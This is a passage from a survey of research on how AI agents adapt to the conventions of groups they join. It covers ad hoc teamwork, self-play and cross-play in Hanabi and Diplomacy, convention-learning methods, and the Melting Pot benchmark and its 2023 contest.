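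More evidence makes this newcomer more confident but no more accurate, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test, run during the interaction, of whether the teammate's actions look like those of the supposed type. Whether the test catches the mistake depends on the statistic used. A coin-tosser would be expected to go for about ten balls in 20, which is what happened, so a simple count would not show the mistake, but a separate count for each half of the field would.

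The belief calculation can also fail completely. If the list holds only "always goes" and "never goes", a teammate that goes one time and not the next matches neither type, and the formula divides zero by zero. Adding up the probabilities instead of multiplying them avoids this and allows for teammates that switch type, but it can also give wrong answers. If a teammate always goes, and the list holds "always goes" and "goes half the time", the belief in the correct type settles at 2/3 instead of rising to 1. Mirsky and colleagues describe other remedies, such as letting beliefs drift back towards their starting values or adjusting an existing model to fit the new teammate.

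Somebody still has to write or train the types. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by estimating what a partner can do, and the agent can reuse these estimates in other tasks. Their first version compared the partner's behaviour with a single plan. Its estimates were unreliable on 225 recordings of 15 people playing a cooking game, because people often followed a different but reasonable plan. Comparing their behaviour with a range of plausible plans gave much better estimates.

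Another weakness of the method for learning conventions is that its usual form treats teammates' types as independent, although they are correlated in a group with a convention. The newcomer therefore doesn't use what it has learned about one member to predict the others, unlike the people in the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues.

### Learning from recent experience

Designers wouldn't need a list of partner types if a neural network could learn to work out what a partner is like from its recent experience. In-context reinforcement learning aims to do this. The network takes in a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards, and should do better as the record grows, without further training. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, using a video game where two cooks with a limited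 view of the kitchen make and deliver soups.

The researchers used partners that had learned the game for training, then wrote four new families of partner by hand for testing, including one that keeps to its own part of the kitchen and one that does only certain jobs. One test track used kitchens from training, and the other used new ones, such as a small room with the pot and the serving counter swapped. The partners never adapted, so any improvement over the 100 rounds had to come from the agent under test.

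| Average score | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO-Offline | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Algorithm Distillation imitates records of other agents learning the game, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from a sample of play, and AMAGO-Offline learns to maximise reward from recorded games. None clearly outperformed random actions. Scores also stayed flat from the first rounds to the last, which is more direct evidence that the agents weren't adapting. Longer records, larger networks and information about the partner's actions made little consistent difference.

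Jing and colleagues warn that testers can confuse coordination with skill at the task unless they vary the partners while keeping the task fixed. In their own tests, the most self-sufficient family of partners could run the kitchen alone, and an agent acting at random scored between 35 and 40 with them in five of the eight kitchens. Trained agents mostly scored 40 with them in those kitchens, and nearly all of that score came from the partner. With the least self-sufficient partners, a random agent scored 0 in one kitchen while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer scored −23.4, because wrong deliveries lose points.

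A low score is ambiguous too. An unusual partner may lead the agent into situations it never saw in training, where it may fail even if it has understood the partner. An agent trained with each test partner would show what score was possible, as a known-rule control does.

These networks learned only the cooking game, so their failure is weak evidence about language models. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models a test that separates the two skills better. Each model solved mazes alone, first with the whole map and then with two incomplete maps that together showed the whole maze. It then worked with a copy of itself, each copy holding one of the incomplete maps. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates as row then column and the other read them as column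 then row. The misunderstanding stayed hidden at first because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. Newer models may well avoid such mistakes, but the solo condition remains a useful control.

### What ad hoc teamwork leaves out

Because teammates share a goal, a newcomer's mistakes normally harm it as much as the others, and nobody needs to punish it. In RoboCup, only the judges penalised a robot for pushing a teammate, and the robot couldn't learn from their marks because it never received them. The tests also can't detect whether an agent follows a convention that doesn't affect the team's score, such as a greeting before kick-off. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, note that the leading algorithms optimise only for reward. Their method adds limits on behaviour, such as avoiding collisions, but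 the designer specifies these in advance, so the agent doesn't have to discover what the group objects to.

Teams are usually small, such as two cooks or five soccer players, and their membership rarely changes during a task. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) found very few studies in which teammates come and go. Researchers have also studied teammates with fixed behaviour more than teammates who adjust to the newcomer while it adjusts to them.

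An earlier soccer experiment by Bowling and McCracken (2005), which Genter and colleagues describe, is closer to joining an established group. The newcomer entered an existing simulated team whose playbook differed from its own. Its teammates gave it a role and treated it like any other member. Over hundreds of simulated games, far more than a robot plays at a tournament, it learned which plays succeeded and which roles its teammates would take in new plays.

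## Agents trained by self-play in Hanabi, traffic games and Diplomacy

Bowling and McCracken's soccer newcomer learned its teammates' plays by playing alongside them, but most game-playing agents train without their future partners. They learn by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, or with agents trained alongside it, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, it often produces agents that play very well with their training partners but badly with anyone else.

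### Why self-play produces private conventions

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an agent whose self-play has fully converged won't lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games, because they can have several equilibria.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each cell shows the score for this car, then the other.

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
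|---|---|---|
| This car keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| This car keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent keeps left with probability *p* and trains with a copy that does the same. Keeping left earns it *p* on average and keeping right earns 1 − *p*, so left is better by 2*p* − 1. If *p* starts at 0.51, left earns slightly more, so *p* rises, which makes left better still, and the agent ends up always keeping left. If *p* starts at 0.49, it ends up always keeping right. Starting values are random, so about half of all training runs end in each convention.

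Each of these agents scores 1 with its training partner, so a tester needs cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately, to find the problem. Two such agents score 1 if their training runs settled on the same convention and 0 if they didn't, for an average of 0.5. Complex games involve many choices of this kind. If a strategy depends on ten independent two-way choices and a mismatch on any of them ruins the game, two runs have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being compatible. Further training doesn't help, because it only makes each agent more consistent in its own convention.

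### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are limited, so players use conventions that give hints extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

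In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired agents trained with the same method.

| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

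The standard agents played almost perfectly with their training partners but very badly with each other. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but another agent took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

Other-play removes some of these arbitrary choices. Swapping the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, so the program relabels them at random in every training game, differently for each player. A convention that gives blue a special meaning then doesn't help, because the partner may see blue as red. Agents can still develop a private meaning for colour hints in general, and one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The card-prediction task trains the agent to predict whether its own cards are playable or safe to discard, which encourages it to rely on what hints literally reveal.

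A simpler game shows how other-play can help a newcomer and where it fails. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Agents trained by other-play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger could single out. But if an established group always pulls the third lever, a newcomer trained by other-play still pulls the tenth and scores nothing. Its training has made it compatible with agents trained the same way but hasn't taught it to notice what the group does.

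Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent can play well with people.

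### Playing with a human-like partner

Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built programs to stand in for human players (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They trained these "human proxies" to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. The players on the site follow the H-Group conventions, which a community of players publishes and teaches (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, 2026). The proxies correctly predict a person's next move 63% of the time in two-player games, but the researchers had not yet tested them in play with people.

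| Agent under test | What it had from the group | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | Nothing | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation of the players | 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Other-play | Nothing | 13.91 |
| Self-play | Nothing | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | A description of the conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing | 5.43 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 games | 2.12 |

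Pairs of proxies score 22.76 on average. An agent trained to play well with a model that imitates the full set of games reached 22.59, so a newcomer with enough data can nearly match the local standard. Imitation alone fails because the agent soon meets situations missing from its examples.

Giving DeepSeek-R1 a description of the conventions served as a known-rule control. The description nearly doubled the model's average score, but at least half of its games still ended with a score of 0. With three players, the description made almost no difference, raising the score from 14.38 to 14.62. These figures come from only 100 games per condition and a model released in early 2025.

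The best agent in the table had no information about the group. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it takes hints literally. This literal reading happens to suit the proxies. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) includes a second bot that it doesn't suit, and also tests coding agents, which are language models that write programs.

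| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between separate runs | With a bot from the 2025 challenge | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more random choices | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.8 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, H-Group setting | 11.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 12.8 |

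Adding more randomness to self-play almost removes the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but the agents do no better with either bot. The training runs all reach conventions that are compatible with each other but differ from the bots' conventions. Off-belief learning scores 19.7 with one bot and 5.2 with the other, like the newcomer in the greeting game that always bows.

In a setting based on the first level of the H-Group conventions, Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well with both bots, although its self-play score fell. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score fell from 13.8 to 1.5. A weaker player can evidently do worse by attempting the local convention than by ignoring it.

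### Arbitrary choices by language models

Language models can arrive at incompatible conventions in a game they were never trained on by self-play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which loses nothing, or can give up 5 to remove a wall so that the guesser sees the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also opt out for a small reward.

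"Light on" could mean cat or dog equally well. If the guesser reads the signal correctly with probability *q*, signalling earns 20*q* − 10 on average. Removing the wall always earns 5, so signalling is only worthwhile if *q* is above 3/4. For two strangers with no shared convention, *q* is about 1/2.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that neither meaning was better, then used "light on" for cat anyway. GPT-5.2, the guesser, treated "light on" as the natural signal for dog. Pairs of different models mostly scored well below the safe score of 5. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. The researchers found that more capable models didn't reliably do better. The small model Qwen3-14B played safe while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than GPT-5.2.

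Hayler and colleagues then told the models to avoid any convention that an equally good one could replace. The models then consistently removed the wall, but they kept choosing the safe option in games where the players could have built up a convention during play. Such an instruction could backfire for an agent joining an existing group. The agent might decline to bow in a group that bows, because waving would have worked just as well.

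### Adding a few observations of the group

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed a remedy for agents that are about to join a particular group. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, gives the agent a few examples of what members did in particular situations. The agent trains by self-play as usual, but its training objective has an extra term:

reward from self-play + λ × log-probability the agent gives to the observed actions

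The weight λ sets how much the observations count. In the game with two cars, if the established drivers keep left and the agent starts at *p* = 0.4, self-play alone gives a slope of 2*p* − 1 = −0.2, so *p* falls and the agent ends up on the right. One observation of a driver keeping left adds λ/*p* to the slope, which is 0.25 when λ = 0.1. The total is then +0.05, and *p* rises until the agent always keeps left. Self-play can teach the agent to drive, so the observation only has to tip its training towards the group's side of the road.

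With a small weight, some runs still don't reach the group's convention. At λ = 0.1, an agent that starts with *p* below about 0.36 gets stuck near *p* = 0.14, where it mostly keeps right but sometimes goes left. With any λ above 1/8, every run moves to the left. Lerer and Peysakhovich recognise that a constant weight can create new resting points like this one, and suggest reducing it to zero during training, though a constant weight caused no visible trouble in their experiments. They also prove that starting from the observed actions never makes training less likely to reach the group's convention in two-player games where each player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the other follows it.

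The researchers tested the method in three games. In the traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid to reach their goals, seeing only what is nearby. They earn 1 point for each goal and lose 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Training with 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, was enough for a newcomer to fit in with nine established drivers. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 observations drove badly.

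In the second game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 languages. A new speaker could learn the existing language by imitation alone, since it has only three symbols to get right. A new listener did very badly by imitation alone, even with several hundred observations, because it also has to learn to move around. It needed relatively few observations when it also trained by self-play.

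In the third game, two agents can gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that hunts the stag alone gets nothing, so agents in self-play learn to gather plants first, and none learned to hunt together in the ordinary training runs. Given a moderate number of observations of hunters, the newcomer often learned to hunt, and it then outscored agents that had trained together. The group's convention was better than the one the newcomer would have found by itself.

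The method assumes that the established members have settled on a stable equilibrium. If their behavior is still changing, or they follow a custom that isn't an equilibrium, self-play trains the newcomer to act differently from them. The observations also need to distinguish one convention from another. For example, seeing a car wait at the edge of an empty road gives no evidence about which side to drive on.

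The examples have to include the situation as well as the action, but an observer often can't tell what a driver saw before turning. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, therefore added data that is easier to collect, a list of members' actions without the situations that prompted them. A second network, the adversary, learns to tell the newcomer's actions from the group's, and the newcomer learns to choose actions that the adversary mistakes for the group's.

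Knowing how often members take each action rules out many possible conventions. With four situations and two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign an action to each situation. If members take each action half the time and the situations are equally common, only six remain. These six include the reverse of the true convention, so the newcomer still needs a few examples that show both the situation and the action taken.

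In tests on a game where a speaker guides a partner to a target, the adversary didn't help with zero or one complete example, but clearly did with two to four. In each of the three tests, the method with some number of complete examples matched rivals that had twice as many. Too short a list of actions can do harm, because a newcomer that sees only one action learns to use it all the time.

### One agent among six in Diplomacy

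Most of the Hanabi tests involve only two players, while in the board game Diplomacy seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. In the no-press version, players can't talk. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but players have to help one another, for example by supporting another player's attack. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so allies need to expect the same move.

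Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, by self-play without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where alliances don't matter, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. To score each player, they squared its number of supply centres and divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so an equal share is 14.3%.

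| Lone agent | Six other players | Lone agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. One DORA agent playing with six SearchBots did somewhat worse than average, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored almost nothing. Those two results alone could mean that DORA is the stronger player and that lone agents generally do badly. Comparing two DORA runs is a better test because both used the same training method. If one run had simply produced a stronger agent, that agent should have scored more than an equal share when playing with six copies of the other. Both agents scored much less, which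 suggests that each run had learned its own way of playing.

The agent in the last two rows began with a network trained on human games and then improved by self-play. It scored 36.3% among SearchBots, which gives a rough idea of how much a strong player can gain when its habits suit those of the other players. Its skill helped it little among DORAs.

A newcomer that waves in the greeting game reduces everyone's score, but in Diplomacy the other players take whatever the newcomer loses, so they have no reason to help it fit in.

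### Staying close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, a way to plan good moves without straying far from human ones. It starts with an imitation policy, a network that estimates how often people would choose each move in a given position. The agent then maximises:

expected reward − λ × distance from the imitation policy

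The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent chooses moves exactly as often as people do, and grows as it favours moves that people rarely make. If the expected reward of each move is fixed, the best policy chooses a move with probability proportional to:

(how often people choose it) × exp(expected reward / λ)

Suppose people attack from the north 80% of the time and from the south 20%. If the two attacks are worth the same, the agent also attacks from the north 80% of the time, whatever λ is. If the southern attack is worth 0.1 more, the agent chooses north 78% of the time with λ = 1, 60% with λ = 0.1 and almost never with λ = 0.01. Even a small penalty therefore makes the agent follow human habits when options are equally good, as they are with conventions, and still lets it avoid human mistakes.

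Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built this penalty into self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that other players vary in how closely they keep to human habits, but uses a low λ for most of its own moves. It can therefore respond to human-like play without having to copy it. The paper also shows why starting from human play isn't enough. An agent that did so but trained without the penalty drifted away from human play during self-play and became worse at predicting people's moves. Diplodocus grew stronger and remained good at predicting them.

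The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, one version of Diplodocus ranked first with an average of 27%, another ranked third with 26%, and DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. Each agent played 50 games, so the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points. The 14-point gap between the first version and DORA is almost three times the standard error of the gap, so it is unlikely to be luck.

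The tournament is weaker evidence about the effect of the penalty itself. BRBot, an agent trained only to beat an imitation of human players, averaged 23%, too close to Diplodocus's score to tell which agent was better. In games among AI agents, where the errors were only about 1 point, the same version of Diplodocus scored 28% and BRBot 18%. A high score also doesn't prove that an agent cooperates well, because the agent may be exploiting the others. Three expert players assessed the agents without knowing which was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

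*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied a similar method to Hanabi and compared the agent with people who had played for more than 500 hours. The agent did better than these experts when each played with a varied set of strangers, but experts playing with other experts outscored the agent. The samples were small, but the pattern suggests that the experts relied on conventions that other experts knew and casual players didn't.

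### Fitting one group or adapting on arrival

Observationally augmented self-play and Diplodocus both use evidence about a group before the agent joins it, and the agent then plays with what it has learned. Lerer and Peysakhovich's cars choose each action from what they can currently see, with no memory of earlier moves. A car trained for a group that drives on the left could therefore collide repeatedly in a group that drives on the right without changing sides. Someone would have to collect new observations and retrain it.

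*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that adapts to new partners during play in a cooking game. The agent sorts recorded play into clusters of similar strategies and learns a response to each. With a new partner, it checks which cluster best predicts the partner's actions, responds accordingly, and switches if the partner changes strategy. This is a form of the type inference used in ad hoc teamwork, except that the types are learned from data instead of written by hand. Like other type-based methods, it can fail with a partner who fits none of its types.

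Testing an agent in groups with opposite conventions, without retraining it in between, shows whether it adapts or is only fitted to one convention. A fitted agent scores well from the start in the group that shares its convention and badly throughout in the other. An agent that adapts may score badly in both at first, but it improves.

Fitting an agent to one group's conventions is often good enough. A delivery robot that will only work in one country can learn in advance which side of the road to use, and this is safer than learning by trial and error. But when a group's habits change, as they did on the beer-review forums, an agent fitted to last year's members gradually becomes out of date.

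## Visitors to simulated populations in Melting Pot and Concordia

Testing whether an agent adapts when it joins a group requires groups it has never met, and writing each one by hand would be slow. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained other agents to act as the group. Their suite, Melting Pot, began with about 85 tests, and Agapiou and colleagues later expanded it to more than 250.

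### Games, co-players and scores

Leibo and colleagues call a game's map, objects and rules the substrate. The co-players that the testers supply are the background population. Together they make a test, or scenario:

substrate + background population = scenario

Developers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents never meet the background population before the test, just as an image-recognition program is tested on pictures held back from its training. Since the agents already know the game, a poor score should mean they had trouble with their new co-players. Nobody retrains them during the test, so they can adapt only from their memory of the current episode, which usually lasts 1,000 steps.

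To build a background population, the designers decide how its members should behave and reward them for it in training. For more complicated behaviour, they write a short script that switches between trained skills. In a game about a polluted river, for example, one scripted player cleans only when others are cleaning. The designers then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that doesn't behave as intended.

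The main score is the average return of the focal agents, the ones under test. A player's return is the total reward it can expect in an episode. With *N* players, of whom *m* are focal agents:

score = (1/*m*) × (*c*₁*R*₁ + *c*₂*R*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*R*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

Here *R*ᵢ is player *i*'s return, and *c*ᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a co-player. If four focal agents play with twelve co-players and earn 60, 70, 80 and 90, the score is 75, whatever the co-players earn.

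Leibo and colleagues explain their choice of tests with the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Visitor mode puts the focal agents in the minority and often tests whether they can notice the local conventions and act accordingly. Resident mode, where they are the majority, usually tests whether their own way of cooperating survives the arrival of a few unfamiliar players. In universalization mode, copies of one focal agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

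In the first two modes, the testers draw each focal agent at random from those the developer has trained, so a developer who trains one agent to cook and another to wash up can't count on getting one of each.

### Four visitors in a green field

Allelopathic Harvest is a game for 16 players in a field of 348 berry plants, which start evenly divided among three colours. Players can eat ripe berries and replant unripe ones in a different colour. They can zap each other, and a player zapped twice in quick succession loses 10 points and is out of the game for 25 steps. A player that replants a berry takes on the colour it planted, so others can see what it has been doing.

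Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with this probability:

0.000005 × number of plants of the same colour

If all 348 plants are green, each berry has a 0.00174 chance of ripening per step, and the field produces about 0.61 ripe berries per step. With 116 plants of each colour, it produces about 0.20, so players do much better if they agree on a colour.

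In one visitor-mode scenario, four focal agents join twelve players who plant green berries. The visitors get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, so they would prefer a red field. According to Leibo and colleagues, they should notice that the twelve are too many to overrule, and should plant green too, because holding out for red would leave everyone worse off.

A simplified calculation shows how this works, and where it stops working. Suppose that players eat berries as soon as they ripen and all get the same number, that the visitors take the red ones first, and that planting and zapping take no time. Over the game's 2,000 steps, the results would be:

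| Share of plants that are red (the rest green) | Points per visitor | Berries per established member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| A quarter | 66 | 47 |
| A third | 76 | 42 |
| All | 151 | 76 |

Visitors who turn a quarter of the field red earn less than they would have by planting green, as the designers intended. If they turn a third of it red, they earn as much as they would have by planting green, while the established members lose 44% of their berries. Twelve determined green planters would make a third hard to reach, but visitors who reached it could get the same score as visitors who followed the convention.

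A visitor could also score well by eating berries and never planting any, which wouldn't break the convention but wouldn't help maintain it either. This shows up in universalization mode, because a field full of the agent's copies would never settle on one colour.

The twelve players plant green because they prefer it, whatever the others do, so strictly speaking they share a taste rather than a convention. A visitor would see much the same behaviour in either case. But persuading a few of these players to switch wouldn't win over the rest, whereas it might if they planted green only because the others did.

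The resident-mode version reverses the roles, so a single player who keeps planting green joins a group of focal agents who prefer red. The designers expect the group to zap it. This tests whether agents can defend their own convention, which is a different skill from learning someone else's, so an average over both modes mixes the two skills.

### Finding a job in the kitchen

Two of Melting Pot's cooking games test whether a visitor can find a useful role. In the first, a counter that nobody can cross divides the kitchen, so no player can complete a dish alone. One focal agent joins three players who already work together. It has to watch how they divide the work, help where it can, and above all keep out of their way.

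In the second game, players can reach the whole kitchen. The three established members each try to do every job themselves and hardly coordinate. A visitor that waits for someone to hand it an ingredient may wait a long time, so it does better to work independently too. Together, the two games test whether an agent can tell a group that divides up its work from one that doesn't, although the kitchens also differ.

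None of the agents in the 2021 tests learned to cook. Even with their training partners, they did no better than an agent choosing actions at random, so their scores as visitors don't measure whether they could have found a role. The ad hoc teamwork experiments also had difficulty separating skill at the task from skill with teammates.

Leibo and colleagues provide a rough guide to what score is achievable. For each scenario, they train an "exploiter" agent on the scenario itself, so it learns how its co-players behave. If a visitor scores badly where the exploiter scores well, an agent familiar with the group could have done better. But the exploiter's score isn't always a good guide. In the river game it was often low, because the exploiter learned only to maximise its own reward and the game required cooperation.

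### When a high score means fitting in

A visitor's return measures how well it follows a convention only if following the convention gives the highest return. A clear example in Melting Pot is a game based on Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the one who prefers Bach gets 3 points and the other gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the points are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets any.

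The established members all choose Bach in one scenario and Stravinsky in another. Comparing a visitor's choices in the two scenarios shows whether it finds out what the group does or always makes the same choice, as with the bowing and waving groups in the greeting game.

In a game based on Chicken, however, a visitor does best by exploiting the group rather than copying it. Two players who choose "dove" get 3 points each. A "hawk" who meets a dove gets 5 and leaves the dove with 2, while two hawks get nothing. When a single visitor joins seven players who always choose dove, the designers regard hawk as the correct choice, since it would average 5 points per meeting, compared with 3 for dove.

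The river game, Clean Up, includes both kinds of test. Seven players earn points by eating apples, which grow only if someone keeps the river clean. In one scenario, three focal agents visit four players who spend nearly all their time cleaning, and the visitors score highest by eating apples and leaving the cleaning to the others. In two more scenarios, the four established members alternate between cleaning for 250 steps and eating for 250. Visitors do well by cleaning while the others eat and eating while the others clean.

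The turn-taking scenarios differ only in whether the established members start by cleaning or by eating, so they are a good test of whether a visitor revises its first impression. The first 250 steps give a visitor reason to misjudge the group in either scenario. If it sees the members cleaning, it may decide that they are cleaners and eat for the rest of the episode, which leaves the river dirty whenever they stop. A visitor that sees them eating first may conclude that they are selfish and never do any cleaning itself.

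Melting Pot's secondary measure, the average return of the background population, would expose exploitation. In Chicken, a dove gets 3 points from a visitor who also plays dove and 2 from one who plays hawk, so this measure falls as the visitor's own score rises. Leibo and colleagues also measure how evenly the returns are spread among the *n* members of the background population, counting any negative return as zero:

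equality = 1 − (sum of the differences between every member and every other) / (2 × *n* × sum of returns)

The sum counts each pair twice. If three members each earn 20, equality is 1. If they earn 10, 20 and 30, the differences add up to 80, and equality is 1 − 80/360, or about 0.78.

When Leibo and colleagues applied these measures, the background players usually earned more with "prosocial" agents, which had trained to maximise the whole group's average reward. In Chicken, these agents raised the background players' returns considerably but left them distributed slightly less equally, probably because not every background player could find a cooperative visitor to take advantage of. The prosocial agents generally scored lower than the self-interested ones. In Bach or Stravinsky, two of the three prosocial types did about as well in training as their self-interested counterparts but performed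 closer to random play with unfamiliar co-players.

A member's return also depends on the game and on the other members, so testers need a baseline to measure the harm visitors cause. They could run the same scenario with ordinary members in the visitors' places and compare the results. In the berry field, they would replace the four visitors with four more green planters and count how many more berries the original twelve eat.

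### A contest won by fixed rules

Developers had a strong incentive to raise their scores in a public contest in 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers chose four games: the berry field, the river, a prisoner's dilemma and a contest over territory. They tried to include only scenarios in which an agent could pursue its own goals while also benefiting the group, but the ranking depended only on the focal agents' average return.

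In the final evaluation, agents from 23 teams played 51 held-out scenarios, and most entries played 80 episodes of each. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline agent. The winner followed a separate set of fixed rules that its programmers had written for each game, and learned nothing from training.

The organisers' *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* (2024) sets out these rules. In the berry field, the agent goes to the nearest ripe berry. If it can't see one, it turns the nearest non-red berry red, and it zaps any green player that comes within range. The team also submitted a version that prefers green. Neither version checks which colour the group plants.

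Several other leading teams chose red in advance. One rewarded its agents in training for planting red and for zapping players who planted anything else. Another wrote rules that made its agent plant red even when the agent preferred green. A third had wanted to reward agents for planting whichever colour was dominant, but ran out of time and chose red by hand.

The practice scenarios included a visit to a group that plants green and a visit to one that plants red. An agent that always plants red should fit in with the second group and clash with the first. The organisers averaged scores over all scenarios and games, so an agent could make up for a poor result with one group elsewhere. If they had ranked agents by the worse of these two results, always planting the same colour would have been a poor strategy.

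The winning agents made some effort to recognise one another. In the territory game, nine players start in separate rooms and earn points by claiming walls. Each winning agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a set sequence, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as an outsider. In the river game, the agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others went to pick apples.

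These signals are private conventions like those that emerge in self-play, except that programmers wrote them. They help agents from the same laboratory cooperate, but they don't help a lone visitor understand strangers. In one video of the territory game, two focal agents use conventions they brought with them to coordinate against the only background player nearby, which doesn't know those conventions. They eliminate that player and then share the territory.

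Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns, and that this was worst among agents with hand-written rules. The top two teams ranked high because of a few games and did very badly in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of its weakest games, the winning agent followed a rule to collect the resources for defecting whenever it saw any.

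The test was also not fully held out, because for ten days before the final, teams could see their agents' scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and make changes. The organisers suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the practice ones. For later contests, they recommend more varied scenarios, rankings for each game and several measures of how everyone fares.

### Inferring abilities from scores

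Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to infer from the contest results what each agent is good at, which its average score doesn't show. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention. If an agent does much worse in scenarios with a certain label, it probably lacks the corresponding ability.

The model uses seven demands: following conventions, being a visitor, reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, coping with time pressure, and treating newcomers well. Each agent has an ability between 0 and 1 for each demand, and a "base chance" that stands in for any demand a scenario doesn't make. The factor for demand *j* in scenario *i* is:

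factor = ability *j* if the demand is present, or the base chance if it is absent

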